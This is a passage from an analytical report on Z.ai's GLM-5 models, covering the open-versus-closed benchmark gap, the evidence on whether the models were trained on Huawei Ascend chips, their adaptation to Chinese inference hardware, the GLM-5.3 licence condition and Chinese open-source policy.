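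DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts GLM-5.2 third among all available models on that index. This ranking leaves out Fable 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn that month, and the same caveat applies to David Sacks's remarks. The tracking page *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2's index score to GPT-5.4's, which puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. Nathan Lambert estimated the gap at 204 days, almost twice as long, after using the model as a coding agent.

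GLM-5.3 gained another 7 points without a new base model. Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* reproduces a post by the testing firm that puts the model level with Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 60, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62). That is the closest any GLM model has come to the American leaders on a broad independent test. The lag was longer in some specialised fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models in cybersecurity but puts it half a year or more behind the closed ones.

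GLM-5.3-Flash, the small version, scored only 3 points less than the full model and cost an average of $0.09 per task, compared with $0.68 for the full model. These figures come from Artificial Analysis' pages *GLM-5.3-Flash* and *GLM-5.3 (max)*.

Much less evidence is available for GLM-5.4, which Z.ai announced on 23 November. It is a "Loop Transformer", a design that sends each token through some of the model's layers twice, using the same parameters both times, so the model does more computation per token without taking up more memory. Z.ai argues that large software projects and long chains of reasoning need extra computation more than extra stored knowledge. It says the model, which has 750 billion parameters, matches the intelligence of models with 2 to 3 trillion. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that the release contained no benchmark scores for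 the model.

Early users of GLM-5.4 were lukewarm. *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, a Chinese hands-on review in TMTPost, found that the model thought at great length and worked slowly, as its design would suggest. Willison gave it his usual test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and thought the result was about as good as GLM-5.3's. Neither test is strong evidence about a model meant for large engineering projects. Z.ai's comparison with much bigger models still has no published support.

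### The gap in December 2026

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, because the firm designed it to stay the same over time. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

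On 3 December the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. The first closed model to reach Kimi's level, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Most major open releases in Raschka's data were two to six months behind at launch. DeepSeek's R1, which caused alarm in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

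Z.ai did not have the best open-weight model in December. It had not published the weights of GLM-5.4, and GLM-5.3 was probably well behind the leader. GLM-5.3 had tied with Kimi K3 in August, but *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points more than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index.

Epoch AI's average lag is slightly longer than Raschka's figure. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points on Epoch's scale behind the best closed one, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. These averages give little support to the idea that open models were steadily closing the gap, but the data end before GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and both Kimi K3 models. By 1 September the gap had narrowed to 5 points,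 according to Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Why months and points can disagree

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on one index and 11 to 12 points behind on another. (The article also treats 93 days as the time Moonshot needed to catch up, but Moonshot needed 64 days, and the other 29 had passed since.) Three months sounds close, while 12 points sounds far on a scale where the model had scored 55 in October. Both can be true because a gap in points is the difference between two models today, while a gap in months is the time since the leaders were at the follower's current level.

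The lag in days and the gap in points change at different times. Between 4 November and 3 December, Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days, although its score had not changed, because time had passed and no better open model had come out. If an American company released a model tomorrow that scored 400 on the Progress Index, Kimi's gap in points would grow from 31 to 63, but its lag in days would not change.

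A gap in points also doesn't convert to a fixed number of days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 14 points below Kimi on Raschka's figures and 84 days further behind. Kimi was 31 points below Fable 5.2 and 93 days behind it. Each point corresponded to six days in the first case and three in the second, because closed models improved faster in the autumn than in the summer.

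Points on different scales can't be compared directly either. Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in August and 44 in October. The model had not got worse, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the scale again. It is therefore impossible to say whether the gap between open and closed models was smaller in August, at 3 points, than in December, at 11 or 12. Raschka's fixed scale avoids this problem, but a fixed test can also mislead, because models eventually get nearly everything right and large differences in ability then produce score differences of only a point or two.

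The best open models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, judging by the length of the tasks they could complete. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a person. Using METR's data, Mozilla found that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so that gap, about 0.8 of a doubling, equals roughly 4.4 months of progress.

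Even a lag measured in months depends on how strictly one defines catching up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically clear margin, which gives an average lag of four months. If the open model has to score higher outright, the same data give a lag of six months.

The measured gap probably depends most on the choice of tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Most of the figures in favour of GLM-5 come from public tests, so it was likely somewhat further behind the frontier than they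 suggest. Epoch and Raschka add that American companies may have had better unreleased models, which would widen the gap further.

A customer choosing a model may care less about how many months it lags than about whether it can do the job. Mozilla concluded that either an open or a closed model would be good enough for tasks of under eight hours. Companies still pay for the best closed models because, as Interconnects put it, they "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

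## Was GLM-5 trained on Chinese chips?

Z.ai has not said which chips it used to train GLM-5. Many websites state that it used only Huawei processors, but none of them cites a source that supports this. Z.ai probably used Nvidia hardware for at least part of the training, though the evidence is indirect. It did adapt the finished model to run on Chinese chips, and it published a fair amount of detail about how. The distinction between training a model and running it matters for the argument over export controls, because training demands more of a chip.

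### Where the claim came from

One of the earliest versions of the claim appeared a few days before the release. Rui Dai, an engineer writing for the coding-tool company Verdent, noted in a developer guide, *GLM-5*, that Z.ai had trained an image model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and added that the company was now "scaling that to a 100,000-chip cluster for GLM-5". The guide lists the cluster among facts known "for certain" from official announcements, but cites none. It also gives the model 745 billion parameters, 44 billion of them active. The real figures are 744 billion and 40 billion.

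The mistaken figure of 44 billion helps trace the claim, because the two often appear together. *GLM-5*, an unofficial website about the model, gives the same wrong figures without a source. It says Z.ai trained GLM-5 "entirely on Huawei Ascend chips using the MindSpore framework", which is Huawei's software for building AI models. In *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5*, a user called wildcatqz shared text that matches parts of that site almost word for word. On 22 February a blog post, also titled *GLM-5*, combined the two versions into a claim of 100,000 Ascend 910B chips running MindSpore, again with 44 billion active parameters. The writers seem to have copied from each other, or from a common source older than Z.ai's own figures. AI Productivity's *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* gives the right total size but repeats the claim of 100,000 processors.

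The claim gained authority when people began to credit it to Reuters. On 11 February, Reuters reported that Z.ai said it had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The wording is awkward, and readers could take "developed using" to include training. But the article mentions training only when describing what the Chinese government encourages companies to do, and it doesn't mention MindSpore.

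Maxime Labonne nevertheless credited Reuters with the full claim, including the part about MindSpore, in his launch-day post. A copy titled *GLM-5* on another site seems to preserve his original wording, which called the training "as much a geopolitical statement as it is a technical one". The current version of his post still credits Reuters but replaces that remark with a warning that Z.ai has not confirmed the claim.

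Digital Applied's *GLM-5 Released* (2026) shows signs of a similar correction. It lists the training hardware as "Unconfirmed" and notes that Reuters wrote only about inference, but its discussion of the model's implications still calls GLM-5 proof that "frontier AI training does not require NVIDIA hardware". Machine Herald (2026) cited Digital Applied as a source for the training claim on 16 February, but warned that nobody had independently verified it.

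The Next Web later reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on about 100,000 Huawei processors, the same round number. Its report could be based on separate information, but the number had already been circulating for four months.

A cluster of that size would also have been far larger than the job required. The first stage of GLM-5's training took roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An Ascend 910B can do about 350 trillion operations a second at its peak. If the chips reached 30 per cent of that in practice, the calculation is:

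6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 350 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 650,000 seconds, or about a week

Z.ai would also have struggled to buy 100,000 Ascend 910Bs. Chinese distributors charged around 120,000 yuan for each chip in 2024, so that many would have cost about 12 billion yuan. The company's two main lines of business brought in 724 million yuan in 2025, according to figures in *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (Mo, Pan and Chen, 2026). Z.ai could have rented the chips or used part of someone else's cluster, so none of this rules out Ascend training, but it does make the 100,000 figure hard to believe without a source.

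### The case for Ascend training

The best argument for the claim is that Z.ai had just trained another model on Huawei hardware and heavily publicized it. On 14 January 2026 it released GLM-Image, which generates pictures from text. According to Invezz (2026), the company said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) and other trade press treated this as a milestone.

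*Refining Words in Pictures* reports that GLM-Image scored 95.24 per cent on a test of rendering English text in pictures, close to the 95.61 per cent scored by Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Z.ai did not disclose how many chips or how much computation it used for the model.

GLM-Image is a limited precedent for GLM-5, though. One of its two parts resembles a language model and lays out the picture step by step, and the other fills in the fine detail. Huawei's MindSpore project said that Z.ai had built the first part on Ascend, from data preparation to large-scale training, but did not say this about the second. The first part has about 9 billion parameters, roughly an eightieth of GLM-5's total, and Z.ai started it from an existing language model rather than from scratch.

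Huawei's own work is a better precedent for training at this scale. In 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model is almost exactly the size of GLM-5. At the speeds assumed above, the first stage of GLM-5's training would have taken about four months on 6,000 chips. So it was possible to train such a model on Ascend, at least for the company that designs the chips and writes their software.

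Z.ai also had a reason to try training on Chinese chips, since American export rules kept it from buying Nvidia's best ones. But it could have kept using Nvidia chips it already owned, or rented others from Chinese cloud providers.

### The case against

In January, Z.ai advertised that it had trained a small image model on Huawei hardware. When it released its flagship, GLM-5, four weeks later, it advertised only the chips that could run the model, writing in its launch post of "deploying" GLM-5 on non-Nvidia chips. Training GLM-5 on Chinese chips would have been a larger achievement, and it is hard to see why Z.ai would keep quiet about it while courting investors and the Chinese government. It may have feared drawing more American attention to its suppliers, but that did not stop it from naming Huawei in January.

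When GLM-Image came out, the South China Morning Post cited a person familiar with the matter who said that Ascend's usefulness for training Z.ai's flagship models, such as GLM-5, was "still to be determined". Z.ai must have finished most of GLM-5's pre-training by then, given the February release. If Ascend's usefulness was still undecided, the company had presumably used other chips for that pre-training. However, the claim comes from a single anonymous source.

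Z.ai's researchers do not name the training hardware in the parts of their technical report, *GLM-5*, that deal with training, but they left some hints about the reinforcement learning stage:

- They tried versions of one operation written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and saw the model's performance collapse within a few training steps. Ordinary Ascend chips cannot run CUDA code.
- They settled on a function from PyTorch, a software library that competes with MindSpore. So the story that Z.ai trained the whole model with MindSpore is probably wrong whatever the chips were.
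- They generated the model's practice attempts in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Huawei's 910C chip has no native support for FP8, as the software engineer Alderson, in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, notes.

Each hint could also have arisen on Chinese chips. PyTorch can run on Ascend through an adapter, and some other Chinese chipmakers offer ways to run converted CUDA programs. Together, though, the hints suggest that Z.ai did at least some of its reinforcement learning on Nvidia chips. They reveal little about pre-training, which used the most data.

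Later statements from the company have not cleared this up. When Z.ai presented its annual results on 31 March, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that it was speeding up its use of Chinese chips to meet a surge in demand. Mo and colleagues quote him as claiming "inference efficiency" that rivalled the leading foreign chips, but they quote nothing from him about training. In August the company's Singapore arm published a summary for European regulators, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology's *The Public Summary of Training Content for the GLM-5 Family* (2026). It covers only data, so its omission of hardware is weak evidence about which chips were used.

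It seems more likely than not that Z.ai trained GLM-5 mainly on Nvidia chips and then adapted it to Chinese ones, though training on a mixture of the two is also quite possible. Either conclusion warrants moderate confidence, and Z.ai could overturn it by stating clearly how many chips it used and of what type.

### How Z.ai adapted the model to Chinese chips

The evidence for inference on Chinese chips is much better. Z.ai lists seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Its technical report explains the adaptation work only for Ascend. An AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's site mentions "deep inference adaptation" for Cambricon but gives no technical detail. Outsiders can try the Ascend version, since Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, links to a guide for it.

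The engineers first had to fit the 1.5-terabyte model into the memory of a single Huawei server, the Atlas 800T A3. They stored the weights of the experts, which make up most of the model, in 4 bits each, a quarter of the original size. They kept the attention layers and other shared parts at 8 bits, probably because every token passes through them and errors there would do more harm. The compressed model takes up somewhat more than the roughly 370 gigabytes it would need with every weight at 4 bits.

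Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Sixteen values spaced 0.1 apart cover that range fairly well. But if one weight in the group is 8, the values have to be about 1 apart to reach it, and most of the other weights round to zero. Z.ai used a technique called QuaRot, which mathematically rotates the numbers to spread extreme values across many others. It used a second method to choose the step sizes. The researchers say the compression caused no "significant accuracy loss", but give no test scores for the compressed model.

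Their second problem was speed. A chip normally carries out a model's calculations as a series of small operations, and each one reads its input from memory and writes its result back. Merging several operations into one avoids many of these trips. Z.ai's engineers wrote three merged operations for Ascend:

- One combines the steps of the indexer, the component that selects which earlier tokens to use. The chip can fetch data for the next part of the work while it calculates.
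- Another fetches the selected tokens and computes attention over them at the same time.
- The last replaces 13 small preparatory steps, and uses the chip's two kinds of calculating unit in parallel.

They also adapted vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that serve models to users. The adapted software prepares the next step while still copying out the results of the last one. When many requests share the same text, such as a long set of instructions, it saves the results of processing that text so the chips don't have to process it again. It can also produce several tokens per step.

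Z.ai's researchers conclude that a single Chinese machine achieves performance "comparable to dual-GPU international clusters", and that these changes cut the cost of long inputs by 50 per cent. Neither claim is specific enough to check. The researchers do not name the foreign chip or say whether "performance" means the speed of one answer or the total output for many users. "Dual-GPU" is also puzzling, because two of Nvidia's H200 chips have 282 gigabytes of memory between them, too little for even the 4-bit version. Labonne put the minimum for the 8-bit version at eight H200s. Perhaps the researchers meant two servers. It is also unclear whether the 50 per cent saving is relative to foreign hardware or to the same Huawei machine before the changes.

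One design choice suggests that Z.ai had non-Nvidia chips in mind early on. DeepSeek had chosen the number of attention heads in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's H800. Z.ai's researchers considered that number "inappropriate for other hardware" and cut it by a third to reduce the computation needed to generate each token. They adjusted the rest of the design to keep the amount of training computation the same.

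### Why training is harder to move than inference

Running GLM-5 requires memory for the weights and some working memory for each conversation. Training needs much more. For every parameter, the chips also have to store the direction of the next correction, a running average of past corrections, and usually a more precise copy of the parameter. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per parameter, or about 12 terabytes for GLM-5, some 30 times the size of the 4-bit version. Z.ai's method, Muon, needs somewhat less. Training also produces intermediate results that have to be stored, and Z.ai's engineers moved some of these to the host computers' memory to save space on the chips.

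No single server can hold all this, so training is spread across thousands of linked chips, and a slow or faulty one holds up the others. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, even though it was using the most mature hardware available. By contrast, if an inference server fails, the operator can send the request to another.

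Training software also needs a second version of each operation, which works backwards from the model's error to calculate how to correct the weights. Merged operations written for inference lack this second version, so engineers who move training to a new chip have to write and test much more code than they would for inference.

Small numerical differences can also ruin a training run, as in the collapse that Z.ai's researchers saw with the CUDA code. Fast versions of the operation that selects earlier tokens for GLM-5's sparse attention did not always pick the same tokens from the same input. This would rarely matter to a user, but in reinforcement learning it meant that the copy of the model being trained was learning from choices it would not have made itself. Z.ai solved the problem with a slightly slower version that always gives the same result. Moving to a new type of chip means using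 new versions of hundreds of such operations.

DeepSeek apparently ran into trouble of this sort. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company, encouraged by the Chinese authorities, had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Huawei's software may have improved since. Still, it shows that a very capable team could fail even with Huawei's direct help, six months before GLM-5 came out.

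### Chinese chips since the release

Z.ai went further with inference in August 2026, when it announced it was serving its small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, entirely on Chinese-made hardware. As Alderson points out, the company did not name the chipmaker or publish figures for speed or power use, and nobody has independently verified the claim. He assumes the chips were Huawei's because he sees no other plausible supplier at that scale.

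By Alderson's estimates, Huawei's 910C is about 60 per cent as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100 and roughly a tenth as fast as Nvidia's current Rubin chips. Rubin also draws more than three times as much power, so on paper it is only two to three times as efficient as the 910C. He guesses the gap is closer to five times in practice, because the 910C's smaller memory limits each chip to fewer requests at once. Electricity usually makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of running such a cluster. Using five times as much would raise the total cost and bring electricity's share to between a third and a little over half. China has enough generating capacity for this, but the added cost would make it harder for Chinese companies to compete on price abroad. Alderson warns that many of these numbers are uncertain.

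Memory may be a tighter limit than computing speed. Advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. To produce one token for a single user, the hardware has to read all 40 billion of GLM-5's active parameters, which take up at least 20 gigabytes in the compressed version. A 910C reads 3 terabytes a second, so it could do this at most 150 times a second, compared with 1,100 times for a Rubin chip, which reads 22 terabytes a second. Operators can serve many users with each read, but storing all their conversations takes up memory too.

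The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Until then, Huawei had relied on foreign suppliers for memory and other parts. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported finding parts from TSMC of Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea in samples of the 910C. Even a model trained entirely on Ascend chips of that generation would therefore have depended on some foreign-made parts.

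Huawei's next chip series, the 950, uses memory made in China. One version, meant for reading the user's input, has slower memory than the other, which is meant for generating the answer. Alderson takes this as a sign that Huawei cannot get enough fast memory. He may be right, but Huawei could also be saving money, since in 2025 Nvidia announced a chip with cheaper memory for the same purpose. Alderson argues more convincingly that Chinese factories cannot go much below the 7-nanometre class of chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits. He does not expect a Chinese machine of that kind to be in mass production before 2030.

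In July 2026, Liu and Osawa's *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* reported that Z.ai was considering a processor designed for its GLM models. The Standard's *Zhipu AI explores custom chips tailored for its GLM models* said that talks with Chinese chip designers were at an early stage, and that daily use of GLM-5.2 had grown as much as 27-fold in the week after its launch.

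## What does the licence allow, and why did later versions tighten it?

GLM-5's licence lets anyone use, change, sell or host the model for free, as long as copies keep a copyright notice. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 have the same terms. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai began requiring very large companies that sell access to AI models to pass its security review first. Z.ai had safety reasons to be careful with that model, but the condition's wording suggests that the company also wanted a share of what big cloud companies earn from its work.

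### What the MIT licence grants

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the MIT licence for ordinary software in the 1980s. In fewer than 200 words, it lets anyone who obtains a copy of the software use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, applies these terms to the model's weights.

Anyone who passes on a copy, or a substantial part of one, has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence provides no warranty, so if GLM-5 writes faulty code that costs a company money, the company has no claim against Z.ai under it.

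The licence restricts hosting even less than copying. A company that runs GLM-5 on its own servers and sells the answers does not distribute a copy of the model, so the licence does not require it to tell customers which model they are using. This is also true of a product built on a modified version, as long as the weights stay on the company's machines.

This worries the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which published a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026. In the foreword, their chairmen write that someone can download a model once, then adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They think such copies are far harder to trace than a piece of telecoms equipment is to find.

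If Z.ai deleted its download pages, people would still have their existing copies and the models derived from them. The licence has no expiry date and no termination clause. Lawyers can dispute whether the owner may withdraw a free licence, or whether copyright protects model weights at all, but winning either argument would not remove the copies people already have. Beijing could stop new releases and Washington could ban the use of old ones, but neither could erase those copies. Z.ai's new terms apply to GLM-5.3 and not to GLM-5.2, so customers who dislike them can stay with the older model.

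### What Z.ai keeps to itself

Z.ai has kept its training data and most of its training code private. OSAI Index's *GLM*, an assessment of how open various models are, found no disclosed data sources for the earlier GLM-4.5 either.

Z.ai has also kept some whole models closed. OODA Loop's *AI joins the 8-hour work day* notes that in March 2026, a month after GLM-5, the company released a faster version, GLM-5 Turbo, under a proprietary licence only. So it was mixing open and closed models well before GLM-5.3.

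The hosted service is a separate product with its own terms. Z.ai sets the price, decides who may sign up and receives whatever customers type in. Jain, an analyst quoted in an article reposted on longform.social, said companies could keep sensitive data away from Z.ai by running GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure, but "the risk flips completely" if they use Z.ai's API.

### The GLM-5.3 licence

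Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing its weights and spent the time on extra safety evaluation. It published the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026). *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian firm noze, gives the date as 25 August, which conflicts with Z.ai's own announcement.

Noze's reviewer read the licence file and found that it follows the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote that condition in full. It applies to a company if both of these are true:

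- The company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business. By noze's account, this means giving other people access to inference or fine-tuning (further training) in a way that gives them real control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
- The company and its affiliates together have had revenue of more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. All their revenue counts, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI.

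Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review before using the Software", or any model derived from it, "for any commercial purpose". Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, though the licence requires it to do so reasonably.

The definition of Model as a Service excludes finished products that build the model into particular features, such as a travel app with an assistant. It also excludes services that only relay requests to models hosted elsewhere, as OpenRouter mostly does.

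A bank with $50 billion in revenue could therefore use GLM-5.3 without a review, as long as neither it nor an affiliate sells access to models. A hosting start-up with $50 million in revenue could also sell access to GLM-5.3 without a review. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would need one, and so would Alibaba and Tencent.

It is less clear whether a large cloud company needs a review to use GLM-5.3 only for its own programmers. The phrase "any commercial purpose" seems to cover that use. But Li Zixuan, a Z.ai executive quoted by IT之家, said the review is compulsory only when a company above the threshold plans to offer GLM-5.3 to outsiders as a model service. This is narrower than the licence's wording, so a company relying on his statement would probably want it in writing.

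Brand and Lambert point to another gap: the English text never defines "affiliates". If a large cloud company owns a fifth of a small hosting company, and that makes them affiliates, the small company needs a review too. The Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines, but that may not help a lawyer in California much.

The condition applies only to GLM-5.3. Its model page lists its licence as "glm-5.3", while GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence, according to noze and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. The licence may explain a little of that difference, but Flash is also less than half the size and much easier to run.

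Noze concludes that GLM-5.3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, the one most programmers use, because the added condition makes one kind of use depend on Z.ai's permission. For almost everyone else, the licence works like the MIT licence.

### Was the reason safety or money?

The safety argument for a review is that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Few criminals own the servers needed to run a model with about 750 billion parameters, so a cloud company that rented it out without safeguards would make misuse much easier. A review would let Z.ai check for safeguards before the company offered the model.

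But the revenue threshold is poorly suited to preventing misuse. A small host needs no review, though it can rent the model to a criminal as easily as Amazon can and probably has a smaller security team. A criminal who downloads the weights needs no review either. If Z.ai had mainly wanted to prevent misuse, it would have had more reason to review hosts of every size.

The threshold makes more sense commercially. The MIT licence lets a cloud company host GLM-5.2 and charge for it without paying Z.ai, while the new terms require the biggest hosts to talk to Z.ai first. On 6 October, Yicai reported in a headline that Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting out models, had added GLM-5.3 and would share the revenue based on usage. Yicai also said that cloud platforms spare model developers from building their own sales networks abroad. Z.ai's shares rose more than 5 per cent.

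The licence does not mention payment, and Amazon might have agreed to share revenue without the new condition, in return for technical help or early access to new models. But the deal came less than six weeks after Z.ai added the condition, which gave it a say over large hosts and seems likely to have strengthened its bargaining position. Z.ai may well have added it partly for safety too.

The condition also affects Chinese cloud companies, which may matter more to Z.ai than Amazon does. Z.ai still earned most of its revenue in China when it released GLM-5. Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds there and develop models that compete with GLM.

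### Other Chinese licences

Chinese developers began using very permissive licences fairly recently. Brand and Lambert note that Alibaba put its own terms on one of its largest Qwen2.5 models, and that DeepSeek did the same with V3. DeepSeek then chose the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025, and many Chinese companies adopted MIT or the similar Apache 2.0 licence that year. In 2026 the companies with the strongest models began to return to more restrictive terms.

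| Model | Can anyone download it? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3-Flash | Yes | MIT: keep the notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | Security review for model-hosting groups above $10 billion in revenue |
| GLM-5.4 | Not by early December | Z.ai plans to release the weights |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Yes | Commercial agreement for companies that sell inference or fine-tuning |
| MiniMax M3 | Yes | Agreement above a revenue threshold; some uses forbidden |
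| Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model | Yes | Alibaba's own licence |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | No | Available only as a service |

Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are openly commercial, since they require an agreement, while Z.ai's require a review. They are also a big change from the terms for its 2025 model, Kimi K2, for which Moonshot asked only that very large services display the model's name. Brand and Lambert describe Z.ai's $10 billion threshold as very high for a licence of this kind, so MiniMax's conditions probably apply to many more companies.

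Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing the weights of its flagship models. By early September it had released those of its largest Qwen3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The release surprised Brand and Lambert. In mid-November Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, but kept the weights private, Bloomberg reported. By contrast, Google and Meta adopted the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for their open models in 2026.

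### Why give the weights away at all?

In June, Brand and Lambert acknowledged in *Latest open artifacts (#22)* that companies' exact motives are hard for outsiders to know. Several commercial reasons are plausible, and more than one could apply.

Many foreign customers will not send their data to a server in China or to a company that answers to Chinese law. With open weights, they don't have to. A German manufacturer can run GLM-5 in its own building, or rent it from a European host, and never deal with Z.ai. Z.ai earns nothing directly from that customer, but it probably couldn't have sold them a Chinese-hosted service anyway, and it gains a user who knows its models and might pay for something later.

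Developers who adopt a model also do useful work on it without pay. Noze found that by 2 September, within days of GLM-5.3's release, outsiders had made three independent versions in one of Nvidia's 4-bit formats and others for Apple computers. One set of compressed files already had 74,544 downloads. Otherwise, Z.ai would have had to pay engineers to make these versions or go without them.

Releasing the weights for free also advertises Z.ai's paid service. Most programmers do not own a server that can run GLM-5.2, so those who read that it is the best open model can most easily try it by subscribing. The South China Morning Post put the price of Z.ai's new coding plan at a tenth of Anthropic's premium plans. By 17 November, according to another Yicai headline, more than 10 million developers had registered on Z.ai's model platform, though this figure does not show how many of them pay.

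Z.ai's older business, installing models on customers' own machines, benefits in a similar way. It brought in about 85 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, according to its listing prospectus. A company or public body considering such a contract can try the open version first, then pay Z.ai to adapt and maintain it.

### What the Chinese government asked for

On 26 August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. According to a news agency's English summary, GMT8 Press' *State Council* (2025), the government promises to support open-source communities, bring together models, tools and datasets, and reward contributors. It encourages universities to count contributions towards students' credits. The Chinese text also calls for an open-source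 ecosystem open to the whole world, and for projects and tools with international influence.

A later policy on manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

These documents show that Beijing wants Chinese open models to succeed abroad, but not that it made Z.ai release GLM-5. DeepSeek had put R1 under the MIT licence seven months before the State Council issued its opinions, and Z.ai had done the same with GLM-4.5 one month before them. The government appears to have endorsed a practice that companies already found useful, though it had been promoting open-source software in general since at least its 2021 five-year plan.

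USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, puts more weight on the effects inside China. Cheap open models help Chinese factories, robotics companies and laboratories adopt AI quickly. Their use produces specialised data about physical work, which could improve the next models in ways that American companies would find hard to copy. On this view, open models would be worth supporting even if no foreigner ever paid for one. (The data would have to come mainly from China, since a model running on an American company's own server does not send anything back to its developer.)

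### The House committees' case

In their findings, the two House committees call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and say that "the monetization phase has begun". In their press release, they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

The committees compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They fear that the same could happen with AI models, which can take months of work to replace.

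Their evidence for a strategy comes from several places:

- the State Council's call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence";
- researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding";
- heavy losses at the leading developers, which state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help to cover;
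- new licences that require some large users to negotiate, and reports that Beijing might limit foreign access.

The quotation from the academy is the most striking because it describes lasting dependence as the aim. But researchers at state institutes recommend many things, and the committees' foreword does not connect this advice to a decision by the government or any company. The committees also accept much of the commercial explanation. They find that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that the United States has no competing open model at the same price and performance.

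### Do Z.ai's prices and losses fit?

Z.ai raised its subscription prices in February. In April it charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.1, about 40 per cent more than for GLM-5.

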